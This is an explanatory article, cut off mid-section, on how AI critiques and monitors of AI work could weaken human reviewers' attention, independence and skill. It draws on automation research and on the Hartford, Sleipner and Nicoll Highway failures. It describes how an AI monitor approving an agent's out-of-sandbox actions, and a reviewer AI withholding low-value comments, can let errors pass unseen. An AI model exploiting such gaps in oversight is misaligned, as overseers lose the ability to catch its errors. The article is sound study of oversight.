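# How AI-assisted oversight could erode overseers' independent judgment

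## What is AI-assisted oversight, and why does the reviewer's own judgment matter?

AI-assisted oversight is the use of an AI system to help a person judge the work of an AI system. This person, called the overseer or reviewer, is responsible for deciding whether an output or behaviour is acceptable. For example, a software engineer might read one AI's list of suspected bugs before approving code that another AI wrote. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight in general as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when its operation or output calls for it. Their definition allows for technical support, and they consider oversight effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe.

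This kind of AI assistance can help people catch more errors. The worry is that, over time, it could weaken their judgment, particularly their ability to catch errors the AI misses.

### Why reviewers need help

Much of the pressure comes from the volume of work AI produces. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Anthropic also classed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 as led by its model Claude. In such work, the model completes most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result, so approval is a large part of the person's remaining job.

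Speed makes oversight harder, because an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps by running commands and editing files, produces intermediate work faster than anyone can read it. According to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a conscientious overseer would have to follow the agent's plan, its written reasoning, the tools it picks and its exchanges with other components. The overseer is usually also the user, who has their own job to finish. The work may also be outside the overseer's expertise. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) gives both speed and limited expertise as reasons why human supervision does not scale easily.

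Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, though they use the term somewhat differently. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) applies it to cases where checks are impractical to make often. Its example is a cleaning robot that should throw out rubbish but keep anything that might belong to somebody. The robot could ask people in the office about any single item, but not about every candy wrapper. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task requires.

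The robot's owners could judge any one object if they had the time, so they have their own judgment to lose. A supervisor in the situation Bowman and colleagues describe may be unable to judge the work even with unlimited time, and may rely on the AI's help for most of their judgment. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before the output exceeds what experts can understand. This will not be true in every field, but where it is, reviewers still have an ability worth protecting.

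### Critiques and monitors

The two main forms of AI assistance are critique and debate. A critique is an AI's written account of the errors it finds in a piece of work. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in daily use at OpenAI, where an AI reviewer reads every proposed code change and comments when it finds a problem worth raising. By October 2025 the system was also handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company. Debate is more elaborate. AI systems argue for and against an answer, and a human judge decides between the arguments.

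An AI monitor reads outputs or actions and flags some for human attention. OpenAI's coding agent works inside a sandbox, a closed-off area with limited permissions, and has to request approval for actions that reach outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a second agent, the monitor, that answers those requests in the user's place. In their illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The monitor reviewed the other 720, approving 713 and refusing 7. In four of those seven cases the coding agent found a safer way to continue, which left three for the user.

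A reader of critiques can still see the whole work, but the user of a monitor sees only what it passes on, so no human would notice an error in one of the 713 approved actions at the time. Without the monitor, though, a person would seldom read all 720 requests attentively. Trębacz and colleagues report that users who face constant requests approve commands they do not fully understand, write rules that allow nearly everything, or switch the restrictions off.

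### One review from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, a company asks an AI agent to change its billing software so that customers who cancel mid-month get a refund for the unused days. The agent writes 400 lines of code across six files. The code has two bugs. It divides the monthly price by 30 regardless of the length of the month, and if the payment service is slow to respond, it sends the refund request again, so some customers are refunded twice.

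A second AI reads the change and writes a critique. It identifies the line that divides by 30 and explains that refunds will be wrong in February and in any 31-day month. The engineer reviewing the change checks the line, sees that the critique is right and sends the code back. The agent fixes the division. The second AI has no comments on the new version, the engineer approves it, and the code goes out to customers with the double refund in it.

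The second AI need not have overlooked the double refund. It may have suspected the problem and left it out. Trębacz and colleagues designed OpenAI's reviewer to favour comments that score well on this sum:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose the second AI puts the chance of a real double refund at 15%, because the payment service might already reject repeated requests. Suppose also that a fix now would save four hours of repair later, and that the engineer would need an hour to check. The expected saving is 0.15 × 4, or 0.6 hours, which is less than the hour of checking even before counting any harm from a false alarm, so by this rule the AI should not show the comment. The rule is reasonable because developers ignore a tool that floods them with doubtful warnings. OpenAI's team knowingly gave up some recall (the share of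 real errors that the tool reports) for precision (the share of its reports that are correct). But an empty critique then means that the AI found nothing worth an hour of the engineer's time, and the engineer may take it to mean that the code is sound. The same team considers it a serious risk that people may come to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

### What a second judgment adds

The engineer confirmed that the complaint about the division was correct, and she could have rejected it if it had been wrong. Beyond that, her value to the company depended on whether she caught the double refund. A second check is useful only where it can succeed when the first one fails. A reviewer who finds exactly the errors that the AI finds does not raise the combined catch rate, which is the share of errors that at least one of them catches.

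Independent judgment here means a verdict that a person reaches without relying on the tool or the reasoning under review, so that the person's mistakes can differ from the AI's. The person does not have to be better than the AI. An engineer who finds a third as many bugs as the AI is still useful if the AI misses some of them. This matters even more at OpenAI, where the same underlying model both writes and reviews the code, so a blind spot in one task could easily be a blind spot in the other. Trębacz and colleagues watch for this and judge that the reviewer has so far stayed similarly effective on AI-written and human-written code, though they say they have no clean direct measurement.

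Relying on the AI can still be reasonable. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about the same system, Trębacz recalls several occasions when an AI comment on her own code looked wrong and she found it was right only after an hour of investigation. Trusting her first impression would have left the bugs in place, but a reviewer who spent an hour on every comment would get through very little code. Gaube and colleagues use the term "appropriate reliance" for the skill of overriding the system when it errs and trusting it when it works well. At its best, this skill lets the person and the AI do better together than either could alone.

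### Attention, independence and skill

The engineer in the example could have missed the double refund for quite different reasons, and each calls for its own remedy.

She may have paid less attention, opening only the line that the critique named and never scrolling down to the code that resends the request. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), on people who work with AI agents, describes how a user may keep prompting, reviewing and approving while attending only superficially to the details. A tester can check for this with a planted error, a known mistake inserted into the work to see whether reviewers notice it. The mistake should be one that any competent engineer would recognise on reading the line. If inattention is the problem, she will miss the error, the log will record a short reading time or an unopened file, and she will find the error once someone asks her to read that file.

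The reviewer may instead have read all 400 lines but lost independence by looking only for the kind of error the AI had raised. The critique was about arithmetic, so she checked the arithmetic everywhere, down to rounding and leap years, but never considered what happens when the payment service does not respond. Reading times would not reveal this. A tester would need to compare two similar groups of reviewers, one that writes down its own findings before seeing the critique and one that sees the critique first. If the second group spends as long on the code but finds fewer of the errors that the AI left out of its critique, the critique has narrowed that group's search.

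The remaining possibility is that she has lost the skill. She reads the right lines with her own questions in mind and still does not see that a repeated request can pay a customer twice, because she last wrote payment code two years ago. This is deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice. To test for it, the tester takes away the AI, gives her plenty of time, and compares her score with her own earlier unaided score or with the scores of similar engineers who kept working without AI. A low score alone is weak evidence of deskilling, since she may never have had the skill. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that people who learn a task with AI from the start may never build the foundation that expertise requires.

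Lost attention and lost independence should recover almost immediately when the conditions of the review change, whereas lost skill returns only with practice. In a real workplace, these losses will often occur together. For example, reviewers who have lost the skill to find problems by reading may also stop paying attention, because they have little reason to read.

Older research on automation classifies these losses differently. Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's advice more weight than the evidence warrants. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, in a discussion of hiring software, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes people who let automated cues replace a careful search. The definition includes two kinds of resulting mistake. An omission error occurs when a person misses a problem, such as the double refund, because the machine did not flag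 it. A commission error occurs when a person follows wrong advice from the machine, as would have happened if the critique had objected to a correct line and the engineer had changed it. Complacency means checking an automated system less closely because it usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the research, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both.

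A count of omission errors cannot identify their cause, since a reviewer can make them after losing attention, independence or skill. Deference alone also does not prove bias. If a reviewer is often wrong on a question and the tool is nearly always right, she may be weighing the evidence correctly when she follows the tool.

### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known argument that automation weakens the people who supervise it is much older than today's AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) wrote about operators in industrial control rooms, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge argued that a designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator watches the automatic system and takes over when it fails.

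Taking over a process requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to keep correcting. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may have become an inexperienced one. Knowledge fades too, because people recall easily what they use often, and this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong and the situation is unusual, so they need more skill than average at that moment. They also need a feel for the current state of the plant. Manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to acquire it, but someone who must step in suddenly doesn't have that time.

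Monitoring is also difficult. People cannot effectively watch a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour, so they need an alarm to detect problems, and someone still has to notice if the alarm fails. Plants tried to hold operators' attention by making them keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper problem is that the company installed the computer because it makes decisions better or faster than the operator, then asked the operator to check those decisions. The operator cannot follow them in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" because, if human judgment was not good enough to make the decisions, it is hard to see on what grounds the human should overrule them.

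Two of Bainbridge's other remarks apply closely to AI critiques. She suspected that operators learn less about a process when a display presents it so well that they don't need to think. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. She therefore suggested that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training, and called this perhaps the final irony.

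Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents, and the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, goes further and claims that capability and oversight risk rise together. That does not follow from Bainbridge's reasoning alone, because a more capable system also makes fewer errors, so total harm can fall even as its reviewers get worse. The reasoning supports a narrower conclusion, that reviewers will be less prepared to find the errors that remain.

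The comparison with control rooms is also limited because a plant operator may have seconds to respond, while an engineer reviewing code can often take an afternoon, run the program and ask a colleague. Bainbridge herself concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they work without time pressure. A code reviewer has less of this advantage when more changes are waiting for review.

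## How did wrong computer results pass into the Hartford roof and the Sleipner platform?

Structural engineers may work on a design for years, so they have time that control-room operators lack. Wrong computer results still got into the designs of two structures that failed. One was the roof of the Hartford Civic Center, a Connecticut arena, which collapsed in 1978. The other was Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform whose concrete base sank in 1991. Nobody died in either accident. The programs did only arithmetic, but the engineers had much the same job as a reviewer of AI output, because they received far more results than they could recalculate and had to decide whether to rely on them.

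### Precise but wrong

Engineers often compute the forces in a complicated structure by finite element analysis, which divides the structure into many small pieces. For a concrete wall under water pressure, the pieces might be blocks that share corners. The program approximates how each block deforms between its corners with a simple pattern, and it solves for the corner movements at which all the forces balance. It then calculates the stress inside each block, or the force per unit area, from the block's deformation.

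The answer is an approximation, and a poor one if the blocks are too large, because a large block can deform only in a simple pattern and cannot reproduce stress that changes quickly over a short distance. *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), an exercise from the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, includes a test on a simple wall with a known exact answer. With two blocks along each edge, one standard way of reading the results gave a bending moment only a third of the true value. Getting the error below 5% took 32 blocks along each edge, more than many practising engineers would think reasonable.

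Leaving part of the structure out of the model is a different kind of mistake, and using smaller blocks does not correct it. The program analyzes only the structure the engineer describes. If the real building carries a load where the model has none, the program can calculate the model's forces exactly and still be wrong about the building. Neither mistake necessarily makes the output look odd, and the results have the same number of decimal places whether or not the model is right.

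### The Hartford roof

The engineering firm Fraoli, Blum and Yesselman proposed a space frame for the Hartford roof, a deep lattice of steel bars that can cover a large hall with few columns. *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* (Martin and Delatte, 2001) describes the design using the 1978 report by Lev Zetlin Associates (LZA), which the city's investigating panel hired. The roof measured about 91 by 110 metres and rested on four pylons. Diagonal bars connected an upper and a lower layer of horizontal bars, each layer laid out in 9.14-metre squares. The design departed from normal practice in several ways to save money, so the engineers used state-of-the-art computer analysis to confirm that it was safe. Penn State's *Hartford Civic Center* reports that the computer model saved an estimated $500,000.

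The weight of the roof and any snow on it squeezed the bars of the upper layer. A long bar under compression tends to bow sideways and buckle, and Euler's textbook formula gives the load at which a slender bar does so:

P = π²EI / L²

Here E is the stiffness of the steel, I depends on the shape of the bar's cross-section, and L is the length between the points that hold the bar straight. Halving L quadruples the load at which the bar buckles. The Hartford design relied on extra diagonals to do this by holding each upper bar at its midpoint, reducing L from 9.14 to 4.57 metres. In the finished roof, these diagonals joined the frame some distance below the upper bars, so the support was springy rather than firm, as the designers had assumed. LZA found that the outer bars had no support at their midpoints and that the diagonals held the inner bars in only one direction, which was not enough.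 The engineers had also given the bars a cross-shaped section, which buckles under a much lower load than a tube with the same amount of steel.

The computer results could not reveal the missing support because the model contained only the upper and lower layers and the main diagonals. The program therefore never tested whether the intermediate bars would work as intended. The model also placed the weight of the roof only at the main joints, whereas some of the posts that carried the real roof stood on the midpoints of bars and bent them. LZA concluded that the designer would have detected both the instability and the bending if the model had included these parts.

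LZA calculated that the outer upper bars on the east and west sides were overloaded by 852%, which means about nine and a half times the load they could take. The outer bars on the north and south sides were overloaded by 213%, and the inner east-west bars by 72%. The roof should have been able to hold at least 140 pounds per square foot, but it fell under a total of 66 to 73 pounds per square foot. It collapsed at 4:19 a.m. on 18 January 1978, a few hours after some 5,000 people had left a basketball game.

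### Twice the predicted sag

The engineers had plenty of warning. While the frame was still on the ground, an inspection agency told them that some of the joints had moved too far. After jacks had lifted the frame onto its pylons, its measured sag was twice what the computer analysis had predicted. The engineers were unconcerned and replied that such differences between theory and reality were to be expected. According to Hoke, general counsel of the American Society of Civil Engineers, they pointed out that the calculation had included some simplifying assumptions. When the panels for the edge of the roof would not fit the distorted frame, the project manager told the subcontractor to deal with it or be responsible for the delay, and the subcontractor altered the supports. The year after the roof was finished, a citizen reported that it was sagging dangerously, and the engineers reassured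 the city again.

Their reply was partly right, since every model simplifies and some gap is normal. But the engineers could have asked whether the simplifications explained a gap this large, instead of citing them to dismiss the measurement. The frame turned out to weigh 23 pounds per square foot, against an estimate of 18. Sag is proportional to load in this kind of analysis, so if the prediction was for the bare frame, the extra weight accounts for a sag about 28% larger than predicted. The measured sag was 100% larger. Most of the difference was therefore evidence that the model's assumptions were wrong and that the frame was much less stiff than calculated. The roof's resistance to buckling depended on that stiffness.

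Measuring the real roof was also the most independent check the engineers could have had, because the roof included whatever the model left out. They could have used the measurement to test the program, but they treated the program as the standard. This resembles automation bias, though they were also defending their own design, so trust in the computer may not have been the whole reason. Hoke thinks that they did not understand the program well enough to know whether it suited the roof, and that confidence or stubbornness kept them from checking. Inattention seems the least likely explanation, given how many people told them about the problem.

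Other people might have supplied a second judgment. The architect recommended hiring a structural engineer to oversee construction, but the construction manager refused, calling it a waste of money. A photograph taken during construction shows two upper bars visibly bowed, but nobody on site recognised this as a sign of buckling. Hartford's department of licenses and inspection normally required an outside peer review for a project of this size but did not require one here. LZA believed a review would probably have found the design faults. That seems plausible for an omission this large, although outside reviewers have also approved designs that later failed.

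The designers disputed LZA's findings. Another firm, Loomis and Loomis, agreed that gross design errors had caused the collapse but thought that the bars had first failed by twisting, not by bowing sideways. In a later journal article, Loomis, Loomis and colleagues compared their analysis with the sag during construction, the snow load and the position of the wreckage, and judged twisting to be the primary cause with a high degree of probability. A consultant for the architect's insurer blamed a faulty weld connecting the scoreboard to the roof, but no other investigator agreed. The parties settled out of court six years after the collapse, so no court ruled on the cause. How the first bar failed matters little here, because LZA and Loomis both found that the roof was grossly inadequate from the day the builders completed it. Loomis and Loomis also used computer analysis, which could reveal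 the fault once somebody used it to check for the right kind of failure.

### The Sleipner platform

Norwegian Contractors had built eleven concrete platform bases of the Condeep type before Sleipner A, so its engineers knew the structure far better than Hartford's engineers knew theirs. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) describes a base 110 metres high with 24 hollow concrete cells, four of which continued upwards as shafts to carry the deck. The 32 small triangular gaps between the cells were called tricells. They were open at the top, so they filled with water once the base was deep enough. The air-filled space on the other side of a tricell wall gave little support against the water pressure.

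To attach the deck, the builders lower the base until it is almost submerged, float the deck over it and pump water out of the base to raise both. The base must go about 20 metres deeper than it will ever stand at sea. On 23 August 1991, in a fjord near Stavanger, Sleipner A was about 5 metres short of the planned depth when a tricell wall failed and water poured into a shaft. The 22 people on board escaped unhurt. The base sank within 18 minutes and imploded on the way down. Collins and colleagues value the structure at $180 million and the total loss at about $700 million.

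The designers could not have made every wall much thicker, because a base that is too heavy will not float properly. They also took professional pride in removing material that the analysis showed to be unnecessary, according to *Resonating Cultures* (Wackers, 2004), a study based on company reports and interviews with the engineers. They specified the outer walls of the cells at 490 millimetres instead of 500. Martin and Delatte quote a related argument by the engineer Henry Petroski about Hartford. He argues that designers who calculated by hand could not trim every part to its minimum, so they left some excess strength, which could absorb mistakes. A computer lets designers remove that excess, which leaves less room for error in the computer's own results.

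The company's global analysis, the finite element calculation for the whole structure, divided it into 23,000 pieces. Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991) reports that investigators for Statoil, the platform's operator, found that the calculated shear forces in the area of the failure were only 53% of the correct values. Shear is the force that tends to make one part of a wall slide past the next, and in a wall under water pressure it is greatest at the ends.

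Part of the reason was a mesh that was too coarse. The computers of the time could model the complete platform only with few blocks in each wall. The engineers then found that the tricell walls were too long for their thickness, so they filled in the sharp corners with concrete, which shortened the walls and added little weight. Wackers reports that colleagues thought this a smart solution. But it also reduced the number of blocks in the modelled wall from six to four. The blocks were also skewed. When NAFEMS repeated the calculation with similarly distorted blocks, the shear was about 48% wrong at the middle of a block and about 62% wrong if an engineer used that value for the end of the wall. Barry (2013), in *The Loss of the Sleipner A Platform*, a student paper that relies on earlier accounts, adds that the analysts extended their values to the end of the wall along a parabola, although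 shear under even pressure follows a straight line.

### The hand calculation

An engineer can calculate the shear at the end of a tricell wall by hand, using a horizontal strip of the wall one metre high. In NAFEMS's simplified geometry, the strip spans 5 metres between its supports, and water presses evenly on one side.

Water weighs about 10 kilonewtons per cubic metre, so at a depth of 65 metres, roughly where the wall failed, the pressure is

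p = 10 × 65 = 650 kilonewtons per square metre.

The whole strip carries 650 × 5 = 3,250 kilonewtons. The strip is symmetrical, so each end must take half:

V = p × L/2 = 650 × 2.5 = 1,625 kilonewtons.

The correct force on each end of the strip is about the weight of 165 tonnes. The global analysis would have given about 860 kilonewtons, which is 53% of the correct value.

The method is reliable because it needs so little information. Half the load has to go to each end of the wall, whatever the wall's thickness, the stiffness of its concrete or the number of blocks in the computer model. NAFEMS notes that the bending moment and the force along the wall are harder to find by hand, since they depend on how much the corners give, but the shear is exact. The real span may have differed somewhat from 5 metres, but a 10% error in the span would change the answer by 10%, far too little to hide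 a shortfall of 47%.

NAFEMS concludes that hand calculation would have been enough and that the wall needed no finite element analysis. This overestimates what the shear calculation alone could have done, because the engineers also had a wrong figure for the wall's strength.

Collins and colleagues express the pressures as heads, the depths of water that would produce them. The wall had to withstand 70 metres, or 105 metres with a safety factor of 1.5. It failed at about 65. The design formula from the 1977 Norwegian concrete code put failure at 120 metres because it overestimated how much the compression acting along the wall strengthened it. Estimating the shear at 53% of its true value had the same effect as lowering the requirement from 105 metres to about 56. A table of the four combinations shows how much damage each mistake could do.

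| | Actual strength (65 m) | Strength by the code formula (120 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct shear (requirement of 105 m) | The wall fails the check | The wall passes |
| Computed shear (requirement appears to be 56 m) | The wall passes | The wall passes |

Either mistake alone was enough to get the wall approved. An engineer who had worked out the right shear by hand and then put it into the code formula would still have approved the design. Statoil's investigators similarly said that correct forces would not have led to a correct design, because the joint between the walls needed its own detailed analysis. The hand calculation would have helped indirectly. Seeing a result almost twice the computer's, the engineers would have known that the analysis was badly wrong at a particular place and had good reason to study that place closely.

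A second engineer using the same code would have repeated the mistake about strength, however carefully they worked. Collins and Vecchio, whom the design firm Olav Olsen brought in after the accident, used a different theory of reinforced concrete, which University of Toronto researchers had developed from their own experiments. Their first computer run predicted failure at a head of 62 metres. They already knew the wall had failed, so the prediction is weaker evidence than one made in advance. But it suggests that the check's independence mattered more than whether a person or a computer did it.

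### The steel that was missing

The builders also placed steel according to the wrong numbers. Stirrups are bars that run through the thickness of a wall and help it resist shear. In the tricell walls they stopped just below the place where the failure began, because according to the calculations they weren't needed higher up. T-headed bars, which are steel bars with a plate at each end, crossed the corner but were too short to anchor the wall well. Collins and colleagues calculated that continuing the stirrups upwards, or making the T-headed bars about half a metre longer, would have let the wall resist roughly another 20 metres of water. That would have kept Sleipner A afloat, though with less than the required safety margin.

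Wackers describes some design history that was not in the calculations. In the 1970s, cracks had appeared in the tricell corners of an earlier platform, Statfjord A. Engineers changed the shape of the corners and added bars bent like bicycle handlebars to stop cracks from spreading, and later Condeep designs kept this solution. The first drawings for Sleipner A also had the bent bars, but Norwegian Contractors then asked whether it could use straight T-headed bars instead. These were easier to place, and it had an unused batch in stock. Olav Olsen checked the straight bars and agreed.

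At another point somebody proposed putting a minimum amount of steel at every level, whatever the computer results were. The engineers rejected the idea because the steel would have cost money, added weight and taken up space in already crowded walls, and they trusted the results enough to think it unnecessary. The rule would have been crude, but it would have protected the wall against errors in the analysis because it did not depend on the analysis.

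### Who chose what to check

The engineers on Sleipner A did check results by hand. According to Collins and colleagues, the software examined several thousand locations under several hundred combinations of loads and identified the critical ones for the engineers to check. This is a sensible use of limited time if the software ranks the locations correctly. But the global analysis underestimated the shear at the ends of the tricell walls, and the strength calculation overestimated what they could bear. The software therefore did not list them as critical, and the engineers had no prompt to check them.

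The hand checks could catch errors only at locations that the software had flagged, so they could not catch an error that kept a location off the list. In this case, the same wrong numbers that led to a weak wall also kept that wall off the list. More careful work on the flagged locations would not have helped, because the engineers needed another way to choose where to look. A person who reads only the actions that an AI monitor has flagged is in the same position.

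The form of the results made it unlikely that anyone would notice the error unprompted. According to Wackers, the printed report had graphs for only some details and loads, and much of the rest went as digital data straight into the program that calculated the reinforcement. Statoil's investigators criticised the design work because it included few independent evaluations of the global analysis and relied on a computer without sufficient control of the separate steps.

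Quality assurance was extensive, and Collins and colleagues call it expensive and very formal, but it missed the error. Statoil had wanted its own staff to spend fewer hours on design reviews, so it gave the contractor more responsibility. It hired an outside firm, Veritec, to verify the work, but Veritec examined only the documents that Statoil selected. These limits don't fully explain the failure, because reviewers came very close to the problem. Veritec expressed concern about irregular blocks in the model. Norwegian Contractors then had two consultants examine every instance of skewed blocks, who proposed correcting some of them. The design team decided that the ones in the tricells would not matter and left them in.

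The team had reasons to accept the skewed blocks in the tricell model. A handbook for the software said that results were generally good with skew angles of up to 45 degrees, and these blocks were skewed by 13 and 26 degrees. Similar blocks had also passed review on an earlier platform, in a different part of the structure. But both reasons concerned whether the blocks met the standards of finite element work. Nobody seems to have compared the resulting shear with a figure from outside the model. In terms of the three losses, the reviewers paid attention but lacked independence.

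### Was there an error to see?

Wackers rejects the usual account of Sleipner A as a story of fundamental errors, and even says there was no error. He argues that investigators who knew about the sinking could see a mistake in what had looked like sound engineering at the time. No rule prohibited skewed blocks, and each decision went through review. The team did its job as well as it could and optimised the design by the standards of its field. He contrasts this with the view of a professor who told him that any second-year student with a slide rule would have seen that the results could not be right.

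Wackers is persuasive about how the decisions looked to the people who made them. Few of them seem careless given what the team knew, which is a good reason to doubt that telling reviewers to be more careful will prevent the next failure. But his conclusion is too strong. In 1988, engineers could have applied the rule that each end of the wall carries half the load, without any knowledge of the accident. It was harder to single out this wall among thousands of locations, but the cracks in Statfjord A had already shown that the tricell corners were vulnerable. An engineer who listed a few places to check from experience, before seeing the software's list, could well have included those corners.

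Events at another platform support the case against the shared method. Norwegian Contractors was building a base for Shell's Draugen field when Sleipner A sank, and its representatives came to Shell the same day to explain the probable cause. *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen*, an industrial history from Industriminne Draugen, reports that the Draugen design contained the same error. The same methods had produced both designs, so the second gave no protection against the mistake in the first. Shell stopped work on the base and ordered analyses from its own staff and from outside experts. After about three months, these agreed with the contractor's tests on full-scale models, and construction resumed. Shell's manager for the base, Sigbjørn Egeland, recalled that he had had "boundless confidence" in the contractor before the sinking, and that afterwards Shell had to test every important conclusion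 with independent experts.

### The replacement

After the accident, the engineers faced a long search for flaws in their software, while the delay was costing perhaps $1 million a day in lost gas income. According to Collins and colleagues, the engineers decided not to wait and designed the new base with the slide-rule methods used for the first Condeep platforms 20 years earlier. By the time the new computer results arrived, they had designed the entire structure by hand and the builders had finished most of it. The deck was joined to the new base on 29 April 1993.

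Wackers describes a smaller change from the original design. In his account, the new base had thicker walls and better tricell corners but was otherwise largely the same, and engineers used manual calculations to check a new global analysis. They also tested parts of the structure at full scale before each new stage of loading. The two accounts differ on whether the hand calculations came before the computer analysis or served as a check on it, but in both, the engineers had their own figures to compare with the computer's. Barry reports that the new tricell joint was 70% stronger in tests than the original. If the original failed at 65 metres of water, the new joint would withstand about 110 metres, slightly more than the required 105.

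After the accident, the redesign gave Norwegian Contractors and its partners something like an unaided test of their skill. They passed, so the group as a whole had not lost the ability to do the calculation, whatever had let the tricell error through. The redesign is weaker evidence about individuals, because the design team included younger engineers from the technical university in Trondheim, and older colleagues may have done much of the hand work. The second attempt was also easier because everyone knew which part of the structure had failed.

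Such a reserve of skill can run out. The first Condeeps dated from the early 1970s, so some of the people who had worked without modern software were probably still available. Bainbridge had reported the same concern about plants that depended on former manual operators. *How Engineers Lose Touch*, in Invention & Technology, argues that engineering schools were no longer producing engineers with this skill. Until the 1960s, American students drew designs repeatedly, tested materials and visited factories, which gave them a feel for how physical things behave. Later students, according to the article, learned to rely far too much on computer models.

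SINTEF, the research institute that advised Statoil's investigation, called for renewed emphasis on basic structural mechanics in education and for commercial software that automatically warns users about possible errors (Ivar 1997, *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident*). These warnings would help with known problems such as badly shaped blocks, but they would not have alerted Hartford's engineers that their model was missing part of the roof unless the program also had information about what the real roof contained.

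## Why did checks and alarms fail at Nicoll Highway and the Florida footbridge?

Two later projects collapsed despite having outside reviews or automatic warnings, which seem the obvious remedy for failures like those at Hartford and Sleipner. Engineers digging a railway tunnel beside Nicoll Highway in Singapore had instruments on the walls and supports, alarm levels for the readings, and correct advice from an outside expert. In Florida, state rules required a separate firm to verify the design of a footbridge at Florida International University using different software. The collapses killed four people in Singapore in 2004 and six in Florida in 2018.

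### The excavation in Singapore

The contractor was digging a trench 20 metres wide and 33 metres deep, mostly through soft marine clay. Concrete walls held back the clay, and ten levels of steel struts were to prop the walls apart. Horizontal beams called walers, placed between the struts and the walls, spread the force. Workers had installed nine levels of struts and dug about 30 metres down when the supports gave way on 20 April 2004. Endicott (2013), in *Case Histories of Failure of Deep Excavation*, reports that an 80-metre length collapsed and that the six-lane highway beside it sank by as much as 13 metres.

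The failure began where the struts met the walers. Steel plates that stiffened this connection had buckled elsewhere on the site in February, so the contractor replaced them with C-shaped steel channels. Ng (2021), in *Revisiting Lessons Learned from the Nicoll Highway Collapse*, explains that the contractor expected the bigger channels to perform better. Laboratory tests after the collapse showed that the new connection had about half the capacity it needed and lost its strength suddenly when overloaded. The support system should have been able to survive the loss of one level of struts, but it could not, partly because the designers had made the walls too weak on the basis of a computer analysis.

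### Method A and Method B

The designers first used the finite element program PLAXIS to check the program used for the tender design, but then adopted PLAXIS as their main program, so they no longer had a comparison between the two.

The error concerned the strength of clay, which comes largely from friction between its grains. Ignoring any cohesion, the strength is

s = p′ × sin φ′

where p′ is the average pressure between the grains and φ′ is the friction angle of the soil. When a load deforms soft clay faster than water can drain out, the trapped water takes more of the pressure. The grains then press together less firmly, so p′ falls and the clay is weaker than its starting condition suggests. In Method A, the engineer enters the friction properties and PLAXIS calculates the strength, but the simple soil model used here kept p′ at its starting value. In Method B, the engineer enters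 the clay's undrained strength directly, so the program cannot overstate it in this way.

Endicott puts the overestimate of strength at about 18% for this general type of clay, which corresponds to a real fall in p′ of about 15%. This changes the force on the wall by only about 4% at any one stage of digging, but the errors accumulated over many stages, and Method A predicted about half the wall movement that Method B did. Richard Davies, who investigated the collapse for the project's owner, Singapore's Land Transport Authority (LTA), put the overestimate much higher, at about 50%, in a talk reported by the trade magazine Tunnels and Tunnelling. But he agreed on the scale of the consequences, saying that Method A had underestimated the bending in the wall by a factor of two.

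The designers used Method A, which the PLAXIS manual recommended. They also had an economic reason to like it. Ng notes that it saves material by letting a design count on the strength that clay gains as it consolidates.

Ng also shows how an engineer could have estimated the bending by hand. At the bottom of the excavation, assume that the clay pushes sideways as hard as its own weight presses down. With 33 metres of clay at 18 kilonewtons per cubic metre, plus an allowance for loads on the surface, the pressure is about 620 kilonewtons per square metre. If the wall spans 4.5 metres between supports, the bending moment in each metre of its length is

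M = 620 × 4.5² / 8 ≈ 1,600 kilonewton-metres.

The strength of the clay does not appear in this calculation, so a mistake about strength cannot affect the answer. The check is much rougher than the one available for the Sleipner wall, because the true bending also depends on the order of work and the stiffness of the supports. Ng recommends it only for estimating the order of magnitude. He adds that an excavation this deep in this kind of ground would typically have walls about 1.5 metres thick. The walls at Nicoll Highway were 0.8 metres thick, and that alone was a reason to question the analysis.

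About three months before the collapse, a university professor who had looked at two other parts of the project pointed out that the designers should have used Method B. He and the LTA's senior technical staff stressed that the problem was serious. The designers replied that wall movements measured nearby early in the digging supported Method A. This was weak evidence, because Method A's error is small at first and grows as the excavation deepens. Senior managers took no action. The project had a correct, independent judgment, but nobody had to resolve the disagreement before digging could continue.

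### Matching one measurement

As the excavation deepened, the walls moved more than predicted and passed their alarm level. The project team raised the alarm level twice, each time after a back analysis, in which engineers adjust a model's inputs until its results match the measurements. A good back analysis can reveal which original assumption was wrong. Here the engineers lowered the clay's strength in the model until the largest predicted wall movement equalled the measured one.

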